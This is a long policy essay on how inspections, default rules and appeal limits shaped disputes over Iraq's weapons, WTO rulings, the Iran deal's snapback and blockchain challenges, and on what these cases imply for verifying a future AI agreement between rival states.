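Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months, even if Iraq cooperated. The inspectors left on 18 March. The next day he presented the Council with a draft work program for the inspections and regretted that "no more time is available", as UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections* reports. The invasion began on 20 March.

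### A true denial that few believed

The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004. It had about 1,600 people, a list of more than 500 suspected sites, warehouses of captured documents and many of the officials who had run the programs, eventually including Saddam. Duelfer, who led the second half of the search, writes in *Finding the Truth* that the group found no stockpiles, though it did find some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

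Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, although the searchers found no written plan for this. RFE/RL reports that, to deter Iran, he had also left it unclear whether Iraq had such weapons, and that many senior Iraqi officers didn't know themselves until late 2002. Iraq had broken its duty to disclose and had built missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it was telling the truth when it denied having the weapons.

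Its earlier lies had made that denial worth very little, and they weakened the evidence from clean inspections too. Suppose a government was 90% sure in late 2002 that Iraq had stockpiles. If inspectors would normally find real stockpiles within three months in 80% of cases, then finding nothing should have lowered its confidence to about 64%. But Iraq had concealed its biological program from inspectors for four years. If they could expect to find well-hidden stockpiles only 20% of the time, three months without a discovery would lower the government's confidence only to about 88%. (The percentages are invented.)

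Missing records worked against Iraq in the same way. When Iraq finally named people who had taken part in the 1991 destruction, Blix said that records of the quantities must surely exist too. His inference was natural, but he underestimated how thoroughly a government might destroy evidence of its own compliance.

Even so, 88% confidence wouldn't necessarily have justified an immediate invasion. On the earlier figures, a government that confident should wait if a violator has less than about a 5% chance of finishing first. Inspectors with access to every site would probably have kept that chance low for some months. A mistaken war also does far more harm than the 40 assumed in the example. Supporters of the war could answer that they thought the weapons already existed, so the danger in waiting was that Iraq might use them or pass them to terrorists. But inspectors in the country would have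 made that riskier for Iraq too.

Blix's estimate of months looks reasonable in hindsight. By early December 2003, about seven months after his group began work, David Kay, who led the first half of the postwar search, had concluded that there was no stockpile. He had prisoners to question and no Iraqi government obstructing him, but looting and attacks made the work harder. If Iraq had let inspectors watch it destroy its weapons in 1991, far less searching would have been necessary.

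### What faster verifiers would change

AI verifiers could have made some of this work much faster. The Survey Group employed hundreds of linguists to sort and summarize captured documents. Current AI models could do a first read of most of those papers, or of the 12,000-page declaration, within hours. They could also check each new declaration against all earlier ones and list the contradictions.

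Other steps were slow for reasons unrelated to reading. Someone had to dig up the bombs, take samples and stop trucks to search them. Interviews were also slow. The FBI agent who questioned Saddam spent several hours a day with him for several months, and learned things in casual conversation that might not have come out otherwise. In a dispute about a data center, inspectors would have to travel there, compare the chips with the declared inventory, check the power meter for tampering and talk to the engineers.

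Nobody has timed AI verifiers on a real compliance case, so how much time they would save is a guess. Suppose an inspection takes six months, half of it reading and analysis and half of it physical work. If AI makes the first half fifty times faster, the inspection takes slightly more than three months. In the earlier example, this reduces the expected loss from waiting from 14 to about 4, so waiting becomes a better choice than acting at once, which has an expected loss of 12. If nine-tenths of the time is physical work, the same AI saves less than three weeks.

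The accused government would have AI too, and could use it to produce thousands of pages of plausible explanations in an afternoon. A verifier could read them just as quickly, but inspectors might have to visit a site to test each explanation. The rules would therefore need to limit how many explanations a government can offer, or make it rank them.

Faster analysis may also help less than better leads. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. AI could help by comparing satellite images, power use and purchases, but only if the underlying intelligence is sound. Otherwise, it would send inspectors to the wrong places sooner. The prewar list of suspected sites didn't lead the Survey Group to any weapons, and many of the tips it received later were scams by people hoping for a reward.

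Preparing before a dispute would probably save more time. Inspectors who live near a data center, as American inspectors lived near the missile plant at Votkinsk, don't have to wait for visas. Sealed meters and an agreed count of the chips would give them a starting point, and with a list of the engineers who work there, they would know whom to interview. An agreement with all this in place could safely set shorter deadlines.

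Shortening the deadline by every day that AI saves would be a mistake, though. If the drug studies are right about where rushed reviews go wrong, some of that time should go to the people who have to question the verdicts before anyone acts on them.

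## Default rules: what happens when nobody agrees

When a deadline passes without a finding, the accused either carries on as before or faces some consequence. A default rule fixes in advance which of these happens, and therefore which side has to gather the votes.

Suppose a council of ten needs seven votes to decide anything. Six members believe a country is running a forbidden project, and four don't. If there is no penalty by default, the accuser needs seven votes to impose one and has only six. If the penalty applies unless the council cancels it, the accused needs seven votes to cancel it and has only four. The same split of opinion therefore leads to opposite outcomes under the two defaults.

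In a council of two rivals, like the one in the draft superintelligence agreement, the default settles every contested case.

An agreement needs one default during a dispute and another if it ends without a decision. The rules can let a country carry on while the others argue and still penalize that country if they fail to agree.

| During the dispute | If nobody decides in time | Who gains from disagreement | Example |
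|---|---|---|---|
| Work continues | No penalty | The accused | World trade before 1995 |
| Work continues | Penalty applies | The accused until the deadline, the accuser after it | The Iran nuclear deal |
| Work stops | Work resumes | The accuser until the deadline, the accused after it | An interim freeze that expires |
| Work stops | Penalty applies | The accuser | An interim freeze followed by automatic sanctions |

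### How a losing country could block a trade ruling

From 1948 to 1995, countries settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A country with a complaint could ask for a panel, which heard both sides and wrote a report. The report had no force until the member countries adopted it by consensus, so the losing country could block it. *Introduction*, an article on the later troubles of the trade system, notes that the country facing the complaint could also block the creation of a panel.

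WTO figures for the whole period list 317 requests for consultations, 158 panels and working groups, and 136 reports. The members failed to adopt 41 of the reports, or 30%. They considered 28 of those and never took up nine others. In a dispute over European oilseed subsidies, the two sides disagreed about the status of the report.

These figures don't show who stopped each report, and some reports may have lapsed because the countries settled. They also leave out the panels that accused countries prevented and the complaints that nobody filed because a veto seemed certain. Still, 95 reports passed. Some will have favored the accused, but countries evidently let some rulings against themselves pass, probably because they expected to bring their own complaints later. A country that hoped to gain a lasting lead in AI would have much less reason to do so.

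The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995, reversed the default. A ruling now binds the parties unless every member agrees to reject it, according to Public Citizen's *WTO and Democracy*. Under this rule, called reverse consensus, even the country that won would have to agree to the rejection.

The new rule protects bad rulings as well as good ones, and Public Citizen, an advocacy group, criticizes how much power it gives the panels. The WTO created an appeals body that could correct errors, but losing countries have since found that they can stall by appealing when there is no court to hear the appeal.

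A country can also benefit from delay under reverse consensus. Vidigal (2025) explains in *Not So Member-Driven After All* that trade remedies aim to bring a country back into line with the rules and don't compensate for the harm it has already done. A country that loses after three years can drop its illegal tariff and keep the gains. The equivalent in an AI dispute would be to stop a forbidden training run but let the country keep the trained model. An automatic finding would be a weak deterrent unless the violator also had to delete the model, and deletion would be difficult to verify.

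### Chemical weapons inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar default at an earlier step. Any member can request a challenge inspection on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so stopping the inspection requires the votes of 31 other governments.

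If the draft superintelligence agreement borrowed this rule, including the ban on voting by the two parties, neither member of its two-member council could vote to stop an inspection. The cap of 20 inspections a year would then be the main protection against harassment, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for access.

However, no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The voting rule isn't the reason, because it makes an inspection almost impossible to stop.

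Part of the explanation is probably that when inspectors find nothing, the accused would call it an acquittal, even if the accuser still has good reason for suspicion. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site hides chemical weapons, and it thinks inspectors would find them 40% of the time if they were there. (Both numbers are invented, but inspectors could well miss weapons because the accused can keep them outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they land, which leaves time to move things.) Requesting an inspection then has a 28% chance of proving the charge and a 72% chance of turning up nothing. A fruitless search should lower the government's confidence only from 70% to about 58%.

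The accuser would also have to reveal some intelligence to tell the inspectors where to look, and it could expect a request to inspect one of its own sites in return. Governments have usually had less confrontational options. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to analyze samples collected in Britain, which required nothing from Russia. A formal request is even less attractive when the suspect has a powerful patron, as Syria did.

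An AI agreement could make inspection requests more routine by requiring each country to use, say, five of its inspections every year. A request would then no longer be an accusation, and nobody would be embarrassed if the inspection found no violation.

### The Iran deal's timetable

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran later broke the limits, Russia or China could veto any new sanctions in the UN Security Council. Under the deal, the old sanctions could therefore return without a Council vote to restore them.

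The text, which the German Federal Foreign Office (2015) published, sets out the steps.

| Step | Time limit | Can the accused prolong it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A Joint Commission of the parties tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days | No, an extension needs consensus |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider it | 15 days | No, more time for the ministers also needs consensus |
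| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | No |
| The Security Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted | 30 days | No |

The whole dispute process under the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), could take as few as 65 days, according to *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* (Hickey, 2020). The advisory board had one member from each side and one independent member, but its opinion was not binding. The complaining country decided for itself whether the others had resolved the issue and whether the breach was significant enough to take to the Council.

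At the Council, the default favored the accuser. The old sanctions returned unless members passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, a process diplomats called the snapback. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, which Sedehi calls a reverse veto in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. The deal spared otherwise legal contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned. Iran warned in the text that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

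The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. On 14 January 2020, Britain, France and Germany started the dispute process. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, on 23 January the parties extended the discussion, and on 4 February they extended it indefinitely.

The steps before a dispute reached the Council were meant to take 35 days, but they were still unfinished more than five years later, and Iran's nuclear work continued throughout. Its stockpile of enriched uranium grew from 372 kilograms in November 2019 to 8,413 in May 2025, against a limit of 300. Its highest level of enrichment rose from 4.5% to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran had little reason to hurry, but it did not impose the delay alone. The Europeans had agreed to the extra time, partly in the hope of bringing the United States back into the deal.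 A fixed limit on the total extension would have forced a choice much earlier, when Iran had far less enriched uranium.

### The votes of September 2025

The snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with Council resolution 2231, which contained it. Because the Council had 30 days to respond to a notice, a country that waited beyond mid-September would have lost the power to use it.

The three European governments gave notice on 28 August. Their UN representatives, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), forwarded it in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. In the notice, the governments listed Iran's excess uranium, its banned centrifuge work and the end of inspections under the deal. They also said that Iran had rejected two compromise proposals in 2022, and that they had recently offered to postpone the deadline if Iran took specific steps.

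On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The resolution needed nine votes to pass but got four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, with nine against and two abstentions (Global Issues, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, which failed by the same margin (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

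If the Europeans had needed a resolution to impose sanctions, the nine votes on their side would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China would have vetoed it. Under the snapback, Russia and China needed nine votes to block the sanctions and could not do it with a veto.

### Two views of whether it was valid

Russia, China and Iran replied that the sanctions had never come back. *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) argues that the Europeans had no right to use the snapback because they had stopped honoring the deal themselves and had not completed its dispute process. If the notice was void, the September votes changed nothing, and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions for good.

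Russia gave more detail at a Council meeting the following March, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). It said the Europeans had failed to deliver the economic benefits they had promised Iran and had kept up sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. It also said the dispute process of 2020 had never really begun because of unresolved procedural problems.

The three governments answered in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that they had followed Resolution 2231 exactly. The resolution requires only that a party to the deal notify the Council of what it believes is a significant breach. They had triggered the dispute process in January 2020, and the deal's coordinator publicly confirmed this the same day. Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never met on that complaint, but the European notice lists a meeting on 26 February 2020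 and several later ones. The two accounts may differ over which meetings counted as part of the formal process.

The resolution's wording favors the Europeans, but their opponents can cite the deal itself, under which the notice should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. Sedehi points out that the Europeans once used the same argument against Iran, when Iran cut back its own commitments without finishing the process. But the parties had agreed to suspend the timetable. If that suspension canceled the right to go to the Council, any complainant that granted more time would be giving up its case, so no sensible complainant would grant it.

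The argument that a country must have "clean hands" to complain is weaker. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has treated it with caution and generally not accepted it, though it hasn't ruled it out. The argument would also make it easy for an accused country to escape a default rule, because in a failing agreement it can nearly always point to a promise the accuser has broken.

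The deal named no court to decide such questions, so each government followed its own reading. Somebody does need to check whether a notice is valid. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback after leaving the deal, and Iran's Mission to the UN recalls that the Council did not accept its right to do so. That refusal guarded against misuse, but five years later Russia and China used the same kind of refusal to resist a notice with a much better legal basis. An agreement could give one official a few days to check each notice and rule only on whether the accuser was a party and had completed the required steps.

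### Sanctions without a committee

A committee of all fifteen Council members was supposed to oversee the restored sanctions, and a panel of experts was supposed to investigate violations. The committee decides by consensus. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes what the committee managed to do in the first nine months, and press reports cover the rest.

| Step | What it required | What happened |
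|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | Nothing, unless the Council voted to prevent it | They returned in September 2025 |
| Hold a Council meeting about them | A procedural vote, with no veto | Passed in March and June 2026, 11 to 2 with two abstentions |
| Exempt assets from the freeze | No objection | 13 requests went through |
| Send the committee's report to the Council | No objection | Blocked in March and June |
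| Update the sanctions list | No objection | Blocked |
| Appoint eight experts | No objection | Blocked |
| Extend the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed in September 2026 |

The exemptions needed consensus, as the experts did. Russia and China let them through, but wrote each time that they didn't recognize the committee. They had little reason to block exemptions, which loosen the sanctions.

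The committee also had no chair, and the dispute over it left the Council's other committees without chairs too. Council members usually agree on all the chairs as a package. Russia and China wouldn't accept a package that included the Iran committee, and the Western members wouldn't accept one that left it out. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls the resulting gap the longest since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979. In August the deadlock was in its eighth month, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

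The Council had a default for missing committee chairs. Under a 2023 rule, its president, who changes every month, takes over the chairs' duties in January, and members informally extended this to later months. This kept urgent business moving, but badly. Presidents had too little time for the extra work, and some members thought that if the committees ran normally, there would be less pressure to agree on chairs. The default also depended on each president's willingness to act. China held the presidency in May and preferred not to circulate the Iran committee's report, so Colombia had to do it in June.

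The expert panel formally existed for a year without any experts. Unlike the committee, it had a fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes, so its supporters needed a resolution to extend it. Russia and China vetoed that resolution on 17 September 2026, before the mandate was due to expire on 26 September. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The American representative said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia said the resolution had no legal basis. After the vote, the United States said it would concentrate on getting a chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel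 in contentious session* (2026). Both of those also need consensus.

The case mostly supports the idea that a default fails at the next step that still needs agreement, but any country that wanted to apply the sanctions still could. France pointed out in March that countries from several regions were asking for exemptions, which they wouldn't do if they were ignoring the sanctions. Sedehi expects other countries to use the legal dispute as a reason not to comply, and expects violations to go unanswered. So the snapback gave willing governments a legal basis for acting but did little to make the others comply. It is hard to tell whether the restored sanctions influenced Iran, because the United States and Israel had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026.

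Better drafting could have removed some of the later obstacles. The experts' mandate could have lasted as long as the sanctions. The parties could have approved a list of experts in 2015, while they were still on good terms, and chosen from it by lot. Security Council Report suggests that when there is no chair, a vice-chair who is staying on the Council could take over, or members could fill the posts by rotation or a random draw. In June Liberia proposed that the UN's own staff report on the sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. These measures would have put investigators in place but would not have made Russia and China cooperate with them.

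### Freezing the disputed work

Iran's stockpile grew more than twentyfold while the dispute process was open. An interim freeze is meant to prevent this.

In the earlier example of a council that is 70% sure of a violation, punishing an innocent country did 40 units of harm, and letting a violator finish did 100. Acting at once had an expected loss of 12. Suppose freezing an innocent country's project does only 5 units of harm, because the country can resume where it left off. The expected loss from a freeze is then 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, provided the freeze stops the work.

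It may not. A country could copy a half-trained model to another site before inspectors seal the first, and nobody can freeze a data center they haven't found. The next table shows the expected loss if the freeze stops a real project only some of the time. (For simplicity, the cost to an innocent country stays at 5, although a longer freeze would cost more.)

| Length of dispute | No freeze | Freeze that always works | Works 80% of the time | Works 50% of the time |
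|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 14 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 9 months | 35 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 19 |
| 12 months | 63 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 33 |

Even an imperfect freeze is much better than waiting without one, but in a long dispute it can be worse than acting at once. If the dispute lasts twelve months, a freeze has to work at least 83% of the time to bring the expected loss below 12.

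The harm done by 5 also depends on what the freeze stops. Many data centers both train new models and serve existing ones to the public, so switching off the power would hurt hospitals and businesses uninvolved in the dispute. Restricting traffic between chips might stop large training runs and leave most everyday use alone, but engineers would first have to show that this works.

The draft superintelligence agreement lets either country veto a pause in a declared training run. A small change to the text would reverse this default, so that the pause would stand unless both countries voted to lift it.

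### False accusations

When a freeze does this little harm, a council should order one on fairly weak evidence. If an illegal project would have a 20% chance of finishing during the dispute, a fully effective freeze is worthwhile whenever the council thinks a violation is more than 20% likely. The council would therefore freeze many projects that it thought were probably legal. A rival could exploit this by making four accusations a year, each leading to a 90-day freeze, and so keep an innocent country's best data center idle almost permanently.

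There is little evidence of such abuse, but nobody has filed a request for a chemical weapons inspection, frivolous or serious. The American attempt in 2020 shows that a government may try to use a default even when its right to do so is doubtful. A freeze on a rival's AI would be more tempting to abuse than either of these, because the accuser would gain from every day the freeze lasted, whether or not the charge was true.

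Compensation would make a false accusation less attractive. Suppose the accuser must pay the full cost of 5 if the inspection clears the accused. An accuser that is 20% sure then expects to pay 4 and expects the freeze to prevent 4 units of harm, so it has no reason to accuse if it is less sure than that. The council would use the same threshold. But if the accuser also gains 3 from its rival's idle chips, it will accuse when it is only 8% sure. The payment would have to rise to almost 9 to restore the 20% threshold.

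Both countries would need to deposit the money in advance, because a payment that required the council's approval would face another veto. Money may also mean little to governments that spend this much on AI, so the agreement could instead allow the cleared country extra computing. An inconclusive inspection is harder to handle, because paying compensation would reward a country for hiding things well, while refusing it would punish one whose records were merely poor, as Iraq's were. One workable rule is to pay if the accused gave full access and not otherwise.

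The freeze should also expire, for example after 60 days, and the accuser should need new evidence to freeze the same site again. The freeze might never end if the accuser could renew it alone, but if renewal required consensus, a guilty country would keep inspectors out for 60 days and then block renewal. The pausing clock described earlier prevents this if it counts only days when inspectors have access, though here it should have no outer limit. The clock should keep running if the accuser causes the delay by failing to send inspectors.

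Consequences should also come in steps. The snapback restored six Security Council resolutions at once, and Iran had warned that it would respond by abandoning its commitments. If small and large breaches carry the same penalty, a country that has already committed a small one has little reason to stop there. An AI agreement could start with extra meters, then freeze one site, and take hardware only after a finding of violation.

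Two rivals are unlikely to let the last of these happen automatically, since a faulty verifier could then make an innocent country lose its chips. The accused would keep its veto over the most serious penalties and could still use it to stall. But stalling would bring it no closer to finishing while its chips were idle, and it could get them running again only by letting the inspectors in.

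## Limits on repeated appeals and charges for failed ones

Even a timely finding has little effect if the losing country can keep appealing it. Limiting the number of appeals shortens the delay, and charging for failed ones discourages further attempts. Both measures can also hurt an innocent country that has lost and needs another hearing.

### What a cap does

Suppose each round of a dispute lasts 35 days, the time the Iran deal allowed for the steps before a dispute reached the Security Council, and each round has an 80% chance of leading to another. The expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five, so the expected delay is 175 days. If the rules allow only two rounds, the expected delay falls to 35 + 0.8 × 35, or 63 days.

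| Rounds allowed | Expected delay | Delay if the loser always appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 days | 35 days |
| 2 | 63 days | 70 days |
| 3 | 85 days | 105 days |
| 5 | 118 days | 175 days |
| No limit | 175 days | No limit |

The last column matters most, because a country that is stalling will appeal every time. In the earlier example, the violator lost money by stalling for three or six months but made a profit at nine. Nine months would take eight rounds of this length, so a cap of two keeps the violator far short of a profitable delay.

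Extra appeals correct mistakes, but fewer each time. Suppose the first finding is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and each appeal corrects half of the remaining errors and never overturns a correct finding. The first appeal clears five countries, the second two or three, and the third about one. Each appeal takes another 35 days.

### An appeal to a court with no judges

The World Trade Organization allows only one appeal. A panel rules first, and its ruling takes effect almost automatically because members can reject it only by consensus. If either side appeals, the ruling must wait for the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats that needs three judges to hear a case. Members appoint the judges by consensus.

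The United States used that consensus rule to block appointments until the court had no judges. The Obama administration blocked some reappointments but later let other people fill the seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The first Trump administration blocked replacements as terms expired, and the court fell below three judges on 11 December 2019. The last judge's term ended in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

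A country that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which can't hear cases, and the dispute stops there. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. At the end of 2022, 25 disputes had appeals pending, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023*. By April 2025, countries had appealed 32 rulings into the void, 11 of them in cases against the United States and two in cases it had brought, according to the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*.

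The total reached at least 33 in February 2026, when the United States appealed a ruling against itself. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) recounts that a panel had found that American tax credits for projects with domestic content broke three trade agreements. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February the United States also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies.

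The United States has legal objections to the court beyond a wish to avoid losing. WTO rules forbid rulings that add to or diminish what members agreed. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) argues that the court did this anyway and so threatened to subject Americans to rules Congress had never approved. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five American complaints: that the court disregarded its 90-day deadline, let judges keep working on cases after their terms ended, gave opinions on questions it didn't need to decide, reviewed members' domestic laws, and claimed that its rulings should count as precedent.

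The complaint about the deadline is relevant to any agreement that allows appeals, because a cap of two rounds does little to prevent delay if the second can continue past its deadline. But leaving the court without judges corrected none of its past rulings, and it also means that nobody can correct a panel's mistakes.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia presented the proposal for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia said talks on reform should not stop the court from working in the meantime. The United States refused to let the court operate fully during such talks, citing 56 breaches it had identified between 2000 and 2019. Yet its July 2023 paper on reform contained no proposals, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records, and in April 2026 it said members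 should first consider whether a reformed system was possible. That looks like a stall, although a government that sincerely thought the court beyond repair might behave the same way.

### Ways around the missing court

In 2020 the European Union and other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members take appeals against each other to arbitrators. EU Reporter's *Interim appeal arrangement for #WTO disputes becomes effective* describes it as a way to preserve an independent second stage. But the duty to arbitrate applies only if both countries have joined (*Appeals after the Appellate Body*), so a country that expects to stall has no reason to join. The EU complained that Indonesia had appealed to the empty Appellate Body although arbitration was on offer (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*).

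A country that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Under a 2021 rule, if the EU wins before a panel and the loser appeals this way without agreeing to arbitration, the EU can impose countermeasures such as tariffs. This lets the EU act on a ruling that nobody has reviewed, but only after the loser has turned down a review. A small country would gain much less from such a rule, because its tariffs would barely hurt a large one.

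An AI agreement could go further and let the original finding stand whenever the appeals body can't hear cases. The losing country would then have no reason to leave the appeals body without enough judges, but a country that expected the original finding to go its way would have one. A better protection is to keep judges in office until their replacements arrive, although the United States objected to something similar at the WTO.

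Another option is to abolish appeals. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final. Without an appeals court, nobody could block the appointment of its judges, but a panel's errors could not be corrected on appeal.

Countries still find panels useful. They brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) notes that the increase came despite the crisis over the court, a crisis the arbitration arrangement has only partly solved. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that panels have continued to follow the absent court's earlier rulings, which may explain why countries still trust them.

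The option to appeal into the void can weaken the winning side even when the loser doesn't use it. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Taiwan in a dispute over India's tariffs on technology goods. According to Third World Network, the two sides then asked nine times to postpone consideration of the panel's report, most recently until 27 October 2026. Both said they wanted more time to talk. But Taiwan knew that India could appeal into the void if the talks failed, so it probably had to settle for less than a binding ruling would have given it.

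### One petition per prisoner

American criminal law shows how a strict limit on repeated challenges can do harm. A state prisoner who has run out of ordinary appeals can file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a federal court to decide whether the imprisonment is lawful. In 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. The act set a time limit for the first petition and, as Chappell writes in *Federal Habeas Corpus*, "slammed the door shut" on nearly all later ones.

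A court must dismiss any claim that a prisoner has raised in an earlier petition, according to *Section 15.43 Successive or Delayed Petitions* (2015). It must also dismiss a new claim unless the claim relies on a new constitutional rule that the Supreme Court has applied to past cases, or on facts that the prisoner couldn't have discovered earlier with reasonable effort. A prisoner who relies on new facts must also show by clear and convincing evidence that, without a constitutional error, no reasonable jury would have convicted. An appeals court decides within 30 days whether a second petition may go ahead, and nobody can appeal that decision.

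Finality has benefits, since witnesses forget and victims want the case to end. Some prisoners benefit from delay. Courts usually postpone an execution while they consider a petition, so a guilty prisoner on death row has good reason to file another. A prisoner serving an ordinary sentence stays in prison while the court decides and gains nothing from delay. *The Hidden Costs of Habeas Delay* (2012) argues that when someone's liberty is at stake, a prompt decision is the whole point of the procedure. Similarly, a country that can continue its project during an appeal benefits from delay, while an innocent country whose chips are idle wants a quick answer.

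The act doesn't seem to have sped up the process. *Habeas Litigation in U.S. District Courts* (King, Cheesman and Ostrom, 2007) studied petitions filed under it, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Interesting Empirical Study of Federal Habeas Proceedings* lists the main results.

| | Ordinary sentences | Death sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from state judgment to petition | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
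| Average time in federal court | 11.5 months | 3.1 years so far |
| Dismissed as too late | 22% | 4% |

Before the act, prisoners with ordinary sentences filed after an average of five years. The comparison doesn't show that the act caused the increase, because state courts may also have become slower. But a prisoner who gets only one federal petition has reason to put every possible claim into it, and that takes time. A country limited to one appeal would probably do the same.

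Prisoners facing execution are far more likely to have a lawyer, which probably explains much of the large gap in late dismissals. A country with few treaty lawyers would run a similar risk of missing its only chance to appeal.

The figures imply that a typical prisoner with an ordinary sentence gets a federal decision a little over seven years after the state judgment. DNA tests have cleared hundreds of American prisoners, often more than a decade after their trials. Evidence that arrives that late has to qualify for the narrow exception. In *The Politics of Fear and Death*, Stevenson argues that political considerations as well as legal doctrine shaped the restrictions in death penalty cases.

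### New evidence and how to abuse it

An AI agreement would need an exception for new evidence too, and a stalling country could exploit it. The country could hold back some server logs during the first appeal and then announce that it had found them. It could commission a new expert report on old data. Or it could update its verifier every month and present each verdict of "no violation" as new evidence.

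The requirement of reasonable effort deals with the server logs, because a government can hardly claim it couldn't find its own files. Banning all new analysis of old records would stop the monthly verdicts but would be too strict, because DNA tests are new analysis of old evidence and have freed people no earlier court had helped. The agreement could instead require that a new analysis use a method that didn't exist during the first appeal, and that independent experts reproduce it before the case reopens.

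The accuser can also abuse the exception. A government that has failed to prove a violation could return every few months with a slightly different satellite image, so the same limits should apply to both sides.

It also helps to keep a penalty in force while a country tries to reopen its case, just as a prisoner with new evidence stays in prison while the court considers the petition. If the country's chips stayed under seal while it sought a new hearing, the agreement could be fairly generous about new evidence, because asking for a hearing would not give the country more time to use the chips. This works only for reversible penalties. Inspectors can unseal chips but can't rebuild shredded ones, so the agreement should postpone irreversible penalties until the appeals are over.

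### How BoLD limits delay

Blockchains have a harder version of this problem, because an anonymous attacker can open as many accounts as they can pay for. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Arbitrum processes transactions on its own network and reports the results to a larger blockchain, Ethereum, without proof that they are correct. Roughly once an hour, someone posts a claim about the results, and anyone can dispute it within about seven days. A dispute delays every user who wants to withdraw money to Ethereum.

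Arbitrum's old procedure narrowed each disagreement to a single step of computing, much as refereed delegation does, but each participant could face only one opponent at a time. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe how attackers could exploit this limit. One attacker posts a false result and nine accomplices post the correct one. The accomplices then challenge the first attacker one after another and lose on purpose, as slowly as the rules permit. Ten accounts could cause a delay of about 20 challenge periods, or 20 weeks if each lasts a week. Honest participants would win once they got a turn, but they would have to wait for it. Because of this attack, Arbitrum let only approved participants take part.

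The confederates' trick would also work in a treaty dispute. A friend of the suspected country could bring a deliberately weak accusation and lose. If the rules banned repeated claims, that loss might block a better accusation from someone else, so an agreement should not let one accuser's defeat bar claims by others.

BoLD, which Arbitrum has used on its main network since February 2025, removes the queue and runs all challenges at the same time. Participants must commit to the full history of the computation as well as the final result, which leaves only one valid way to defend the correct answer at each step. Any honest participant can take over that defense, so a confederate can't lose it on purpose. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* explains that each claim has a timer that runs while its opponents fail to respond, and the claim wins automatically when the timer reaches the limit.

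Alvarez and colleagues show that a dispute ends within two challenge periods no matter how many false claims the attackers make. According to Arbitrum, a challenge on the last day of the seven-day window can delay a result for up to 14 days. A committee then has two more days to intervene if something has gone wrong.

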